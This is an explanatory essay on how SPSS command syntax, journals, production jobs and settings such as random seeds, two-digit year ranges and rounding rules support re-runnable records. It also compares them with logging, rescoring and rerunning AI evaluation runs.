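# SPSS Command Syntax as a Model for Auditable Logs of AI Evaluation Runs

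## What a re-runnable record is for

A re-runnable record is an account of a computation that lets someone else repeat it. People want one when they ask how researchers arrived at a number, such as a regression coefficient in a sociology article or the share of test questions that an AI model answered correctly. A paragraph describing the method rarely explains this fully. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, notes that researchers make many decisions about which data to keep and how to set their programs, and that those decisions can change the result. It adds that tools now exist to capture such decisions in a digital record, but that most scientists do not use them.

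SPSS, a statistics package first released in 1968, has always been able to support a re-runnable record because it runs on written commands, called command syntax. A saved file of these commands shows a reader what the analyst did, and the program can run it again. People who test AI models also face the question of how their scores were produced. SPSS is a useful comparison for the logs they keep, partly because we can learn from where the comparison fails.

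### Written commands first, menus later

Stauber (2018), in *SPSS*, a short history on IBM's community site, traces the package to researchers at Stanford University who began work on it in 1965. To serve the teaching and research needs of the political science department, they had to work with several programs and write time-consuming code with little documentation, so they built one integrated system, the Statistical Package for the Social Sciences. The first release was a batch processor for punched cards. Users prepared all their commands in advance, submitted them together and collected the results later. A reader commenting on the history recalled submitting a deck of cards as a student in the 1970s, waiting overnight for the output and hoping that the commands contained no errors.

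A version for personal computers followed in the 1980s, and point-and-click versions for Windows and Macintosh in the 1990s. These versions kept the command language. When a user fills in a dialog box and clicks OK, SPSS generates the corresponding commands and executes them, as a chapter in O'Reilly's online library explains. According to a UCLA seminar, every SPSS procedure executes as syntax, whether the user clicked or typed. SPSS still works this way. IBM (2026), which bought the company behind SPSS in 2009, released version 32 on April 23, and describes the menus and the command language as alternative interfaces in its guide to running that version unattended.

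An SPSS user who saves the commands has the instructions the program carried out, whereas a notebook would hold only someone's description of them. The UCLA seminar recommends syntax because it is hard to take adequate notes on changes to the data while clicking through menus. The user can paste commands from a dialog box into a syntax file, which is plain text, or recover them from the journal, where SPSS lists the commands of a session. IBM's help page *Working with Command Syntax* explains that saving the commands lets the user repeat the analysis later or run it unattended as a production job.

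### From a test item to a score

An evaluation run gives an AI model a set of test items once and produces a score. The harness is the software that sends the items to the model, collects its outputs and has them scored. *Inspect*, an open-source framework for building evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, divides each evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs every input with a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver obtains an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it.

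Suppose one item in an arithmetic test reads: "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Ana buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The target is 39. The harness inserts the question into a template with an instruction to finish with a line containing the word ANSWER and the result. The combined text is the prompt. The model's output might be three sentences that multiply 12 by 4, subtract 9 and end with "ANSWER: 39". The scorer extracts 39 from that line, compares it with the target and gives a mark of 1. If the model earns that mark on 164 of 200 items, its average score is 82 percent.

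Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on how the path to a score affects it, draws the same chain from prompt to generated text, extractor, normalized answer and score, and treats extraction as part of the benchmark's definition. In the pencil problem, the extraction rule can change the score. If the model adds a remark after its answer line that each box held 12, a rule that takes the last number in the text extracts 12 and marks the item wrong, while a rule that looks for the ANSWER line still finds 39. Normalization determines whether "39.0" or "39 pencils" counts as 39. A model can also leave the line out, or reach the harness's limit on reply length before writing it. The example scorer in the Inspect tutorial marks such a reply incorrect and records that it found no answer, even if a person reading the text would have spotted the right number.

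For free-form answers, the scorer is often a second model that judges the first model's output. One of Inspect's built-in scorers works this way. Unless the user names another model, it has the model under test grade itself, which anyone reading the score would want to know.

Temperature and the random seed control the randomness in a run. Temperature sets how likely the model is to choose a next token (a word or piece of a word) other than the most probable one. At zero, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, normally picks the most probable token every time. A random seed is the starting number for a pseudo-random number generator, and the same generator with the same seed produces the same draws. Inspect can also use a seed outside the model, to shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question in a repeatable order.

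In another of Inspect's examples, the model has to act, running shell commands and Python code over many turns inside an isolated Linux machine to find and submit a hidden string called a flag. The scorer checks only whether the submission contains the flag. A reader could learn almost nothing from a record of that check about how the model found the flag, so a useful log also includes the execution trace, which is the sequence of commands the model issued and their results.

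### Four uses of a record

People put these records to four uses, which make rising demands.

| Use | What a person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Follows how the score came about | The items, prompts, settings, versions and scoring rule, in legible form |
| Rescoring | Applies a scorer to the stored outputs without calling the model again | The full outputs, the targets and a working scorer |
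| Rerun | Calls the model again under the recorded settings | The harness and access to the same model |
| Exact replay | Repeats the run and obtains the original outputs byte for byte | The same model, inference engine and numerical conditions |

A record needs the exact text even for someone who only reads it. The UCLA seminar includes two SPSS commands that both appear to add a respondent's answers to two questions, one with a plus sign and the other with the SUM function. If the first answer is missing and the second is 1, the plus sign gives a missing total and SUM gives 1. "We added the two answers" describes both commands, so a reader needs the syntax to know which one the analyst ran. An account of the pencil question that says only "We checked the final answer" is ambiguous in the same way.

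Rescoring is the natural response to doubts about a scorer. An evaluator who discovers that the last-number rule misread some replies can write a better rule and apply it to the old outputs. This requires no new calls to the tested model, and any change in the score must come from the scoring, because the outputs are the same. It works only if the harness stored the full outputs. If it kept only the extracted answers, the record will contain the 12 but not the 39. If the scorer is itself a model, rescoring means calling it again, which introduces the difficulties of a rerun.

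In a rerun the model generates its text again, and at any temperature above zero the wording will usually differ, so the evaluator has to decide what should match. Verma distinguishes identical bytes, stable outcomes on the task and stable aggregate statistics. The outcome is stable if the model reaches 39 again in different words. The aggregate is stable if the model now misses the pencil item, correctly answers another item it had missed before and scores 82 percent again, even though the results on those two items have changed.

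Exact replay is the most demanding use, and setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee it. That setting removes the random draw, but two executions may still compute slightly different numbers and so pick different tokens. For a byte-exact replay, Verma advises recording the revisions of the model and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the engine and its version, the numerical precision and several details of how the engine schedules and caches its work. A run record, which lists identities, versions and settings, is enough to see what happened and attempt a rerun. Exact replay requires a replay bundle, which adds the prompts, outputs, execution traces and an image of the software. This takes considerable effort, and in Verma's view a test for identical text is appropriate only where the product or the audit requires it.

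With the research files for the first of the two studies in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), an outsider can redo the statistics on 1,800 recorded outcomes but cannot regenerate the calls to the model provider or the execution traces behind them. The files for the second study's main experiment contain 300 tasks with answer keys and the original text of the responses, and a verification program repeats the parsing, scoring and analysis. They also include nine responses that the parser failed to read, which were worth keeping because an outsider can check whether the response or the parser was at fault.

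### Reproducing a result and replicating a finding

The National Academies committee defined reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. A colleague can test reproducibility by running an SPSS syntax file on its data file and checking for the published coefficient. Replicating the finding would require surveying a new sample of people and finding a similar relationship.

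Fields have used "reproduced" and "replicated" in contradictory ways. The ACM, a professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of the two terms to match usage elsewhere. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the result using the original authors' artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means that a different team obtained it using artifacts it had developed independently. Badges issued before mid-May 2020 use the older definitions.

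Rescoring fits the definition of reproducibility because the stored outputs are the data and the scorer is the code. Testing the model on newly written arithmetic questions is closer to replication. A rerun is harder to classify. It is an attempt at reproduction if the test items are the data and the model is part of the code, but if the model's outputs are the data, every rerun collects new data, as repeating a survey does. The classification affects what counts as a failure. The committee expected near bitwise agreement in many cases of reproducibility, which is a fair standard for rescoring with a fixed rule but not for a rerun at a high temperature. For such a rerun, the ACM's wording, that the other team obtains the measurement "with stated precision", is more helpful.

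A matching rerun or rescore does not show that the original score was right. The last-number rule, for example, will extract 12 from the same reply every time, even if 12 is not the reply's final answer.

### Who holds the program

An SPSS user normally has both the data file and a working copy of the program. SPSS is proprietary, so the user cannot inspect its source code, but can run it again without asking anyone. An AI evaluator often has less control. In most of Inspect's set-up examples, the user installs a small software package and supplies an API key, the credential for calling another company's service. The provider keeps the weights, inference engine and hardware, and may change the model behind a name. The evaluator can record everything sent and received and still be unable to repeat the computation that produced the responses. The National Academies committee counted proprietary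 and nonpublic code among the obstacles to transparency in science, and here that obstacle applies to the model being tested.

Models with published weights are an exception, because Inspect can run them on the evaluator's own machines. An evaluator who runs a model this way is much closer to the SPSS user's position, and can keep the model and the engine alongside the log.

With a hosted model, an evaluator can count on being able to read and rescore the log, but a rerun depends on the provider, and exact replay is usually impossible. The SPSS journal lists commands without their output, which does little harm as long as the user can run the commands again on the same data. An evaluation log has to include the model's output, because the log may hold the only copy.

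## Recording and re-running an analysis in SPSS

SPSS does not automatically save the commands it runs in a syntax file. IBM's user's guide for version 29 gives three ways to create one without typing the commands: pasting them from dialog boxes, copying them from the output log, and copying them from the journal. The methods differ mainly in how early the user has to think about keeping a record. Pasting has to happen during the analysis, and the output log has to be switched on beforehand. The journal often has the commands even if the user first thinks of keeping a record months later.

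### A command in full and in short

A command starts with its name and ends with a period. Most commands also have subcommands, which begin with a slash and hold further choices. IBM's guide gives this example:

```
FREQUENCIES
  VARIABLES=JOBCAT GENDER
  /PERCENTILES=25 50 75
  /BARCHART.
```

It asks for frequency tables of job category and gender, three percentiles of each, and bar charts. (A percentile of gender means little, but a reader can at least see that the analyst requested one.) SPSS ignores the difference between capitals and small letters, and for many parts of a command it accepts abbreviations as short as three or four letters. Only the variable names have to appear in full. The following line therefore gives the same results:

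```
freq var=jobcat gender /percent=25 50 75 /bar.
```

The short version is quicker to type, but a later reader could mistake "percent" for a request for percentages. A reviewer comparing two syntax files with a text-comparison program would also see most of the command marked as changed, although the analysis is the same.

### Pasting from dialog boxes

In the dialog box for a statistical procedure, the OK button runs the analysis at once, while the Paste button writes the command into a syntax window. There the user can edit the command, run it and save it. By default SPSS adds each new command below the last one, so a user who pastes every step has the whole analysis in order. In its version 32 guide to the Batch Facility, a program for unattended runs on a server, IBM calls pasting the easiest way to build a syntax file. IBM also tells users to run the pasted commands and check the results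 before saving the file.

Pasting captures the complete command for the choices in the dialog box, including defaults the user may never have noticed. It misses any step the user ran by clicking OK instead. If an analyst recodes a variable with OK and then pastes only the regression that uses it, the saved file will fail on the original data because the recoded variable does not exist there. A pasted command that the analyst never ran can also mislead, because it looks like part of the analysis in the saved file.

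SPSS cannot turn a command back into a filled-in dialog box, at least for complicated tables. A reply in Bob's (2025) thread *Custom Tables Question*, on IBM's user forum, explains that the user can recover the command behind an earlier custom table but not the dialog box settings that generated it. To change the table, the user then has to edit the command, which takes some patience because the dialog box generates longer commands than the table needs.

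Changes to finished output are harder to capture. In *How to find syntax used to recreate edited output?*, Gary H (2022) had retyped a bar chart's title and axis labels and wanted SPSS to make the same changes every time. Rick Marcantonio of IBM answered that SPSS had nothing to do this directly, and suggested switching to the Chart Builder, whose pasted syntax includes the titles. According to another reply, many titles come from variable labels, which a user can change before running the command.

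Retyping the title of a finished table does little harm, but SPSS can also replace the values in its cells, as IBM's guide explains in a chapter on automatic changes to output. A saved table could therefore contain a value that no analysis produced, so an outsider who wants to check a published number should rerun the syntax.

### Copying from the output log

SPSS can print each command in the Viewer, the window that shows results, next to the tables the command produced. To turn this on, the user opens Options from the Edit menu and ticks "Display commands in the log" on the Viewer tab. The user can later build a syntax file by double-clicking a log entry and copying its text into a syntax window.

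Unlike a bare list of commands, the log shows which command led to which table, but SPSS does not add earlier commands to it retrospectively. MoRa (2023), in *logs in output don't show, even after clicking "display commands"*, ticked the "display commands" box after months of work and found that the earlier output still had no commands. David Dwyer of SPSS technical support replied that the commands would have to be run again to appear in the log, and suggested looking in the journal instead.

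Users can easily be wrong about whether the log is on. UCLA OARC's *Beyond point and click SPSS syntax* says that recent versions show commands by default. But in *Commands not showing up in Output?*, Barak (2023) describes a new installation of version 29.0.1.1 in which a command to calculate people's ages from two dates created the variable but didn't appear in the output. Ticking the box to display commands solved the problem. Before starting a project, users should run one trivial command and check that it appears.

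As a partial fallback, the output of each statistical procedure includes a Notes table that always contains the procedure's command, according to a reply to Frank (2022) in *Viewing Syntax command in output*. A reply in Gary H's thread says that this requires the log setting to be on, so it is worth checking in one's own copy of SPSS. Either way, the Notes table would not have helped Barak, whose command created a variable and produced no table.

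### Copying from the journal

SPSS automatically writes a journal of the commands a user runs, whether from syntax windows or dialog boxes. According to Dwyer, the journal also records errors and warnings, and by default SPSS appends each session to the same file. The file is usually named statistics.jnl, and the File Locations tab of the Options dialog box shows where it is.

That tab also lets the user switch the journal off or have SPSS overwrite it at each start. Overwriting keeps the file short, but opening SPSS to look for last week's commands would then erase them.

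IBM's staff have given different answers about how to open the journal file. IBM's guide lists the journal as a source for syntax files but gives no steps. An older IBM help page, *Command File*, says a user can edit a journal to produce a file of commands. Kent State University Libraries' *Using SPSS Syntax* tells readers to open the journal through SPSS's menu for syntax files, after choosing to list files of all types. In January 2024, Wrampe reported in *Journal file (*.jnl)* that the file appeared greyed out, and Dwyer thought the user probably lacked full rights to it.

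Two months later, Barton (2024) described the same problem in *Unable to open .jnl file on Mac*. Barton had already tried Dwyer's remedy of moving the journal to another folder, but it had not worked. Curtis Browning, an SPSS architect, replied that the journal "is not intended to be opened in the Syntax Editor". Browning said it is for keeping a record of past actions and helping to track down problems, and recommended opening it in an ordinary text editor.

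Browning's answer is consistent with the advice to copy from the journal. The user opens the journal in a text editor, copies the relevant commands and pastes them into a new syntax window. Dwyer told MoRa to do the same, working backwards from the end of the file. Kent State's method may work on some systems, but with a text editor the user doesn't need to find out whether it does.

### A trace and a recipe

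The journal and the syntax file both contain SPSS commands. The journal records every command the user ran, in order, while the syntax file contains only the commands the user decided to keep as a recipe for the analysis.

Suppose an analyst sorts survey respondents into four age bands, dislikes the resulting table, deletes the new variable and tries five bands. After an hour on another client's data, the analyst returns and runs a regression with the five bands. The journal records all of these commands, including those for the other client, while a good syntax file contains only the five bands and the regression. A colleague who wants to reproduce the regression would much rather have the syntax file, but a reviewer who suspects that the analyst tried different age bands until one gave a significant result needs the journal.

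Evaluators of AI models face the same choice. A settings file exported from the log of a published run is a recipe for repeating that run. If the evaluator had tried four other prompts first, the file would not show it.

SPSS Tutorials, a teaching website, argues that the journal is no reasonable substitute for a syntax file, and gives five reasons. The most serious is that the journal omits edits made in Variable View, the part of the data window where users can rename variables, write labels and declare which codes stand for missing answers. Suppose four respondents' ages are recorded as 30, 40, 50 and 99, where 99 is the code for a refusal. The mean is 54.75 until someone declares that code missing, and 40 afterwards. A user who does this in Variable View changes the result, but the journal contains no command that explains the change. The journal probably also omits values typed straight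 into the data, because IBM's description of the journal covers only commands from syntax windows and dialog boxes.

Making such changes with commands avoids this problem. SPSS Tutorials' *SPSS Dictionary* recommends the VARIABLE LABELS command for labels because Variable View has no Paste option for them. For users who prefer menus, IBM's *Using Define Variable Properties to generate command syntax in SPSS* suggests using the Define Variable Properties dialog box to generate commands for labels and missing values.

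The journal lists commands in the order they were run, so discarded commands are mixed with final ones, sometimes many lines apart, and work on different projects is interleaved. People who archive a project also usually forget the journal, which is kept in a separate folder. All three problems are easier to manage if the user sets a new name and location for the journal in the options at the start of each project.

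The fifth concerns users who run Python code inside SPSS. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, and SPSS removes it when it copies the code to the journal. If two lines follow the start of a loop over variables, a reader of the journal can't tell whether the second line ran once for every variable or once at the end. Someone who restores the indentation incorrectly may get code that runs but does something different from the original.

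This list is undated but old, since the first reader comment below it is from November 2013. Neither Anu J R's *IBM SPSS Statistics 32 at a glance* (2026) nor IBM's *Release notes* for version 32 mentions any change to the journal. According to the notes, the release fixes defects reported by customers, but IBM doesn't list them, so it could have fixed the Python fault at some point without announcing it. Commands will stay mixed together as long as the journal is chronological. A user can test for the other two faults in a few minutes by renaming a variable in Variable View, running a short piece of indented Python and checking the end of the journal.

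Users can also damage the trace themselves. In *Viewing code* (2022), another forum thread, Marcantonio warned that the journal can become large and suggested occasionally deleting unwanted parts. This makes the file easier to use, but it no longer shows everything that happened, and a reader can't tell what was removed. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Setting parameters within the SPSS software*, calls the journal "an audit trail of sorts", and the qualification is fair. Anyone who may have to account for an analysis should keep an untouched copy of the journal in the project's archive and tidy a separate copy.

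Tidying has its own risks. Commands from dialog boxes, the log and the journal often include the line EXECUTE, which makes SPSS read through the data and carry out any calculations still waiting. IBM's guide says that these lines are generally unnecessary and slow things down with large files, so a careful user might delete them all. The exception involves the function LAG, which fetches a value from the previous row:

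```
COMPUTE previous=LAG(sales).
EXECUTE.
COMPUTE sales=sales*2.
```

If sales in three successive months were 10, 20 and 30, the variable "previous" is 10 in the second month with the EXECUTE line. Without it, SPSS doubles the sales before it calculates LAG, and "previous" becomes 20. Both versions run without an error. After cleaning up a syntax file, the analyst should therefore run all of it on a copy of the original data and compare the output with the old results.

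### Building a production job

To set up an unattended run, the user chooses Production Job from the Utilities menu, adds one or more syntax files, sets the output's name, location and format, and saves the job as an .spj file. SPSS joins the syntax files in the order listed and runs them as one job. If the first file prepares the data and the second makes the tables, swapping them will break the job or, worse, produce tables from unprepared data. The .spj file stores the order, so an archive of the syntax files is incomplete without it.

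The user also has to specify which layout rules the files follow. Under the interactive rules, which apply in a syntax window, each command ends with a period and can start anywhere on a line. Under the batch rules, each command must start in the first column, and any further lines must be indented. A file may not run under the batch rules if the Syntax Editor's indentation function has tidied it. Production jobs cannot use encrypted syntax files.

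Another setting determines whether SPSS stops at the first error or continues with the next command. Continuing is convenient for a long overnight job with independent parts, but dangerous when later commands depend on earlier ones. For example, if a command that should remove respondents under 18 fails because of a misspelled variable name, every later table will include them and still look normal. Stopping is usually the better choice when other people will rely on the output.

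SPSS can save the results in its own Viewer format or as Word, Excel, HTML, PDF or text. Text is easy to search and compare, but it replaces each chart with a line naming an image file. The output file can also be incomplete. The command OUTPUT NEW starts a new output document, and SPSS saves only the document that is active when the job ends. To keep the earlier results, the syntax has to save them explicitly.

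To run a job at a fixed time, the user gives a short launch command to the scheduling program of the operating system. On Windows, its basic form is:

```
stats --production filename.spj
```

The computer has to stay on until the job ends. A user with access to IBM's server product can instead run the job in the background on a remote machine and collect the output later.

*Automating tasks in SPSS using production jobs* (Wheeler, 2014) presents a small Windows script, run on a schedule, that deletes the old data file, downloads a new one and then starts SPSS with the saved job. The script is meant to run the same commands on newer data each time. But anyone who later wants to repeat a particular run needs the data file from that day, which the script has deleted. Saving each download under a dated name would solve this, though it would use more disk space.

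### Values supplied at run time

A production job can also leave blanks in the syntax for someone to fill in when the job starts. IBM calls the blanks runtime symbols, and their names begin with @. The worked example in IBM's *Creating a production job* uses this syntax file, automaton.sps:

```
CD @location.
GET FILE=@datafile.
FREQUENCIES VARIABLES=@varlist
   /BARCHART.
```

The first line sets the working folder, the second opens a data file, and the rest makes frequency tables and bar charts. When setting up the job, the user gives each symbol a default value and a question for SPSS to show at the start, such as "Where is the data file?"

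| Symbol | Default value | Does SPSS add quotation marks? |
|---|---|---|
| @location | The folder with IBM's sample files | Yes |
| @datafile | demo.sav | Yes |
| @varlist | gender inccat | No |

File and folder names need quotation marks in SPSS syntax, but a list of variables must not have them. If the sample files are in a folder called C:\Samples and the user accepts the defaults, SPSS executes these commands:

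```
CD 'C:\Samples'.
GET FILE='demo.sav'.
FREQUENCIES VARIABLES=gender inccat
   /BARCHART.
```

The variable inccat is the person's income category. Suppose the user types the name of last year's data file in the second box and only "gender" in the third. SPSS then opens a different file and makes one table instead of two. The text of automaton.sps does not change, and the job's default is still demo.sav. A colleague who receives both files and runs the job with its defaults will get different results and no error message. To repeat the run, the colleague needs the syntax, the three values, the SPSS version and any random-number settings.

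A launch command can include the values, and this makes them easier to keep. IBM's guide has an example that ends as follows:

```
--production /Users/Simon/job.spj silent --symbol @sex male
```

The word "silent" in the launch command stops SPSS from asking for values, and SPSS puts "male" wherever @sex occurs in the syntax. A script that contains this command also records the value, whereas a user who types the value in a dialog box has to write it down separately. If the command for a silent job leaves out a symbol, SPSS uses the default without asking, so the user may not notice the omission. The version 23 examples in IBM's *Command line options* supply the values after the word "macro" instead of "symbol", so an archived launch command may need that word changed before it works in a later release.

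The number of values to record grows quickly when one syntax file is run on many data files. *Batch Reporting and Processing with IBM SPSS Statistics* (Peck, 2023) starts with a file of 107,367 teachers in 19 countries, from an international OECD study of school students. One extension command splits it into a file for each country. Another, SPSSINC PROCESS FILES, runs the same syntax on each file in turn and updates a placeholder for the current file's name. The user can have it write messages to a log file and choose whether it continues after an error. By default, it discards the contents of the Viewer after each country, so the syntax has to save the report before it ends.

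Peck's syntax also prints the name of the data file as a title on each report, so a reader who has only the report for one country can see which file it came from. It could print the variable list, or any other value that changes from run to run, in the same way.

Evaluators who use the Inspect framework usually name the model in the launch command too. The file that defines the test items and the scorer may therefore not show which model they tested, so the log has to include the model's name.

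### The Batch Facility and older jobs

Organisations that have the server product can run syntax through the Batch Facility, which has no windows or menus. On UNIX it is the only way to run SPSS in batches. The user starts it with a command such as this one, from IBM's guide:

```
statisticsb -f "C:\syntaxjobs\bank.sps" -type text -out C:\output\bank.txt
```

The SPSS Batch Facility accepts one syntax file at a time, so someone with several files has to start it several times. When it encounters an error, it ends and returns a nonzero code, which a scheduling script can check and then alert someone. The text output in IBM's example includes the commands with line numbers and ends with the number of commands, errors and warnings, so it is a convenient place to start when checking an old job.

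The administrator or user can create a profile, a file of commands that the Batch Facility runs before the syntax file every time. IBM suggests using it for settings that control the output. The profile is easy to overlook when archiving an analysis, and a colleague who receives bank.sps without it does not have all the commands that ran.

Production jobs from before version 16 have the extension .spp and no longer run. SPSS includes a program, prodconvert, that creates an .spj file with the same name. The new job may behave differently. It saves charts as PNG images if the old job used one of two Windows formats, and it ignores the old settings for remote servers. If the old job saved only the charts, or everything except the charts, the new one saves all the output. The conversion does not change the syntax files, which is a good reason to put as much of an analysis as possible in them.

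### Logging in Stata and SAS

Two other statistics packages, Stata and SAS, divide these records up differently.

| Record | SPSS | Stata | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands selected for running again | Syntax file | Do-file | SAS program |
| Commands in order, without results | Journal | Command log (cmdlog) | None as standard |
| Commands together with results | Viewer output with the log switched on | Log | The log has the program's statements and messages, and the results go elsewhere |

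Stata has two kinds of log, and the user normally has to start each one. The full log contains the commands and the results as they appeared on screen. The command log contains only what the user typed, so it is shorter and easier to turn into a do-file. If the user runs an existing do-file, however, the command log contains only the line that started it, so a reader also needs the do-file to know what happened. The SPSS journal has the advantage of being on by default.

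SAS writes a log automatically whenever a program runs. Besides the statements, warnings and errors, the log usually gives the number of observations that each step read and wrote. If a step that removes incomplete questionnaires reads 474 observations and writes 310, a reader can see that it removed 164 and judge whether that is plausible. An SPSS journal would contain the command that removed them, but the reader would have to run it again on the same data to find out how many it removed.

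## Why the same SPSS commands can give a different answer later

A syntax file contains the analyst's instructions, but SPSS also uses information from outside the file, such as today's date, the settings on the user's computer and the current contents of a database. If any of these changes, the same commands can give a different answer, often without an error message. An analyst who knows about these problems can prevent most of them with a line or two of syntax.

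### Two-digit years

Many older data files give years with only two digits, so SPSS must infer the century. According to IBM's *Data Options*, it does this by default with a 100-year range, from 69 years before the current year to 30 years after it. The range therefore moves forward every January.

Suppose a text file gives a respondent's date of birth as 06/01/57, meaning June 1, 1957. The following command calculates the person's age on the day of the interview, June 1, 2020:

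```
COMPUTE age=DATEDIFF(DATE.MDY(6,1,2020), birthday, "years").
```

| Year in which SPSS reads the file | Range for two-digit years | Birth year for "57" | Computed age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1957 to 2056 | 1957 | 63 |
| 2027 | 1958 to 2057 | 2057 | −37 |

An age of −37 would stand out in a short list, but in a survey of 1,000 people it lowers the average age by only 0.1 years. A later command that groups everyone under 18 will also count this 63-year-old as a child. The errors accumulate, because another birth year drops out of the range each January. The year 1956 dropped out at the start of 2026, and SPSS has read "56" as 2056 since then.

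To fix the range, the analyst puts this command before the one that reads the data:

```
SET EPOCH=1920.
```

SPSS then places every two-digit year between 1920 and 2019, whatever the current date. No range of 100 years can include both a woman born in 1919 and a child born in 2019, so a survey with both needs four-digit years. Dates already saved in SPSS's own data format are not affected, because SPSS stores the full date. Switching to PSPP, a free program that runs many SPSS commands, would not help much. GNU's manual for PSPP describes an automatic range that also begins 69 years back, and PSPP applies it to two-digit years in date functions as well as in data files.

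Some syntax uses the current date on purpose. An example from SPSS Tutorials calculates how many days ago each patient entered hospital by comparing the admission date with $TIME, the current moment. If the same commands are run a week later, every result is seven days higher. This suits a daily report, but anyone reproducing a published table has to replace $TIME with the date of the original run.

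### Random numbers

Analysts use random numbers to draw samples, assign people to treatment groups and run simulations. SPSS has two random number generators, each with its own starting value. IBM's *SET*, the reference page for the command that changes SPSS's settings, gives these defaults:

| Generator | How to choose it | How to set its starting value | Default starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
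| The older generator, which is the default | SET RNG=MC | SEED | 2000000 |
| Mersenne Twister, available since release 13 | SET RNG=MT | MTINDEX | 2000000 |

IBM considers the Mersenne Twister more reliable for simulations. It keeps the older generator, which the Options dialog box calls "Version 12 Compatible", for users who need to reproduce random results from version 12 or earlier.

It is easy to set the wrong starting value. Suppose a syntax file contains SET SEED=123456789 and then draws a sample. On a computer that uses the older generator, it will draw the same sample each time. A colleague who has chosen the Mersenne Twister will probably get a different one, because SEED has no effect on that generator. Naming the generator and its seed together avoids the problem:

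```
GET FILE='survey.sav'.
SET RNG=MC SEED=123456789.
SAMPLE .1.
```

The last line keeps about a tenth of the respondents. The position of the SET command matters too, because SPSS changes the seed as it draws numbers. IBM draws the same 10 percent sample twice in its programming guide for version 28, reopening the file and resetting the seed before the second draw. If an analyst sets the seed only at the top of a long syntax file and later adds another random step near the beginning, every sample after that step can change.

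The sample also depends on the order of the rows. SPSS draws one number for each row, so if someone sorts the file by age before taking the sample, the same sequence of numbers will select different people. The analyst can avoid all these problems by saving the selected rows as a separate data file, so that later users can repeat the analysis without drawing the sample again.

If the syntax doesn't set a seed, the user's settings determine whether the starting value is fixed or varies between sessions. Stata is more predictable. According to Stata's *set seed*, the program uses the seed 123456789 every time it starts, so the first random number between 0 and 1 is always 0.348871704556195. But a user who has already drawn numbers in a Stata session will get later ones from the sequence, so it is still best to set the seed in the do-file.

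### Rounding

Computers cannot store most decimal fractions exactly. Dominic Ricottone's wiki gives the example of 9.62 − 5.82 − 9.21 + 6.91. The exact answer is 1.5, but a computer using standard 64-bit numbers gets 1.499999999999998. If an analyst then rounds to the nearest whole number with the SPSS function RND, the result could reasonably be 1, because the stored number is below 1.5, or 2, because the true answer is 1.5.

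The FUZZBITS setting determines how far a number can fall short of the halfway point and still round up. It counts in bits, the binary digits at the end of the stored number. For numbers between 1 and 2, the last bit is worth 2⁻⁵², so a setting of 6 allows a shortfall of roughly 2⁶ × 2⁻⁵², or 0.000000000000014. A setting of 10 allows 16 times as much. IBM changed the rule between releases, and IBM's *FUZZBITS Subcommand (SET command)* gives the values that restore the older behaviour:

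| Behaviour | FUZZBITS | Rounded result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Release 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Releases 11 and 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Current default | 6 | 2 |

If these numbers were grades and the pass mark was 2, a student would fail in release 10 and pass in release 11. The user could easily be confused, because SPSS stores new variables at full precision but normally displays them with two decimals, so the screen would show 1.50 beside a rounded value of 1. IBM has a support page, *Unexpected results when computing numbers or rounding*, for users who find that RND gives different results in different releases.

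Most SET changes last only until the end of the session, but SPSS keeps the FUZZBITS value for later sessions. If an analyst sets it to 0 to reproduce an old table and forgets to change it back, new work will also use the old rule. Ending the old syntax file with SET FUZZBITS=6 prevents this.

### Changed defaults and personal settings

Most of the changed defaults in the change history on IBM's reference page for SET concern memory or the appearance of the output. In release 15, for example, SPSS began to show value labels instead of codes in tables. A table that had rows for 1 and 2 would then have rows for "Male" and "Female", with the same counts. A person would see at once that the tables agree, but a program comparing the text of the old and new output would report differences throughout.

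Release 15 also changed the default sorting method, which might affect results if two rows tie. For example, if a patient has two visits on the same day and the analyst sorts by patient and date and keeps the first row, a different sorting method could put the other visit first. IBM's history doesn't mention ties, but Stata's *version* warns that its newer sorting method orders tied rows differently. Adding a unique visit number to the sort removes the ties.

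IBM has withdrawn some settings altogether, including five in release 28, so an old syntax file that uses one may need editing. An outdated setting is at least visible in the file. Settings that a user changed elsewhere are harder to find, and some of them affect the numbers:

- BLANKS determines what SPSS does when a numeric field is completely blank. By default it treats the value as missing. If the ages in a file are 30, blank and 50, the mean is 40, but a user who has set BLANKS to 0 will get 26.7.
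- MXLOOPS limits how many times SPSS repeats certain loops. The default is 40. If a loop counts the months needed to pay off a loan, and the analyst once raised the limit to 100, a colleague with the default will get 40 months for a loan that takes 60.
- A choice in the Options dialog box determines whether SPSS pastes an EXECUTE line after each calculation. Two analysts can therefore make the same choices in the same dialog boxes and end up with syntax that treats the LAG function differently.

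IBM also warns, in *Overview (SET command)*, that the defaults vary from system to system. An analyst can run the SHOW command at the start of an analysis to print the current settings, then save that output with the syntax so that a later user can compare it with their own settings. If a syntax file needs unusual settings, PRESERVE saves the existing ones and RESTORE brings them back afterwards.

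### Data, text encoding and add-on commands

A syntax file usually identifies the data by a file name or a database query. In one of IBM's examples, SPSS asks a database for every row of a table called CombinedTable. If someone corrects an entry or adds customers the next day, the same query will return different data. Saving the query result as an SPSS data file keeps a copy of the original data, and keeping a copy also solves the problem for a file that is downloaded again for each run.

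New data can change the type of a variable. When SPSS reads a file from another program, it classifies each numeric variable as a quantity or a set of categories, based partly on the number of different values. The usual cut-off is 24. If one month's file has 23 different values for the number of visits to a doctor, from 0 to 22, and the next month's has 24, SPSS will treat the visits as categories in the first month and as a quantity in the second. A procedure that relies on this classification may then summarise them differently. Setting the type in the syntax keeps it the same from month to month.

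File names cause trouble when the user moves to another folder or computer. IBM points out that SPSS looks for a file without a full path in the current working folder, which can change often. If the working folder is last year's and also contains a file called survey.sav, SPSS may open that file without warning. A full path solves this on the analyst's computer but usually fails on anyone else's. IBM suggests defining the folders once at the start with FILE HANDLE commands, so that a colleague has to change only those lines.

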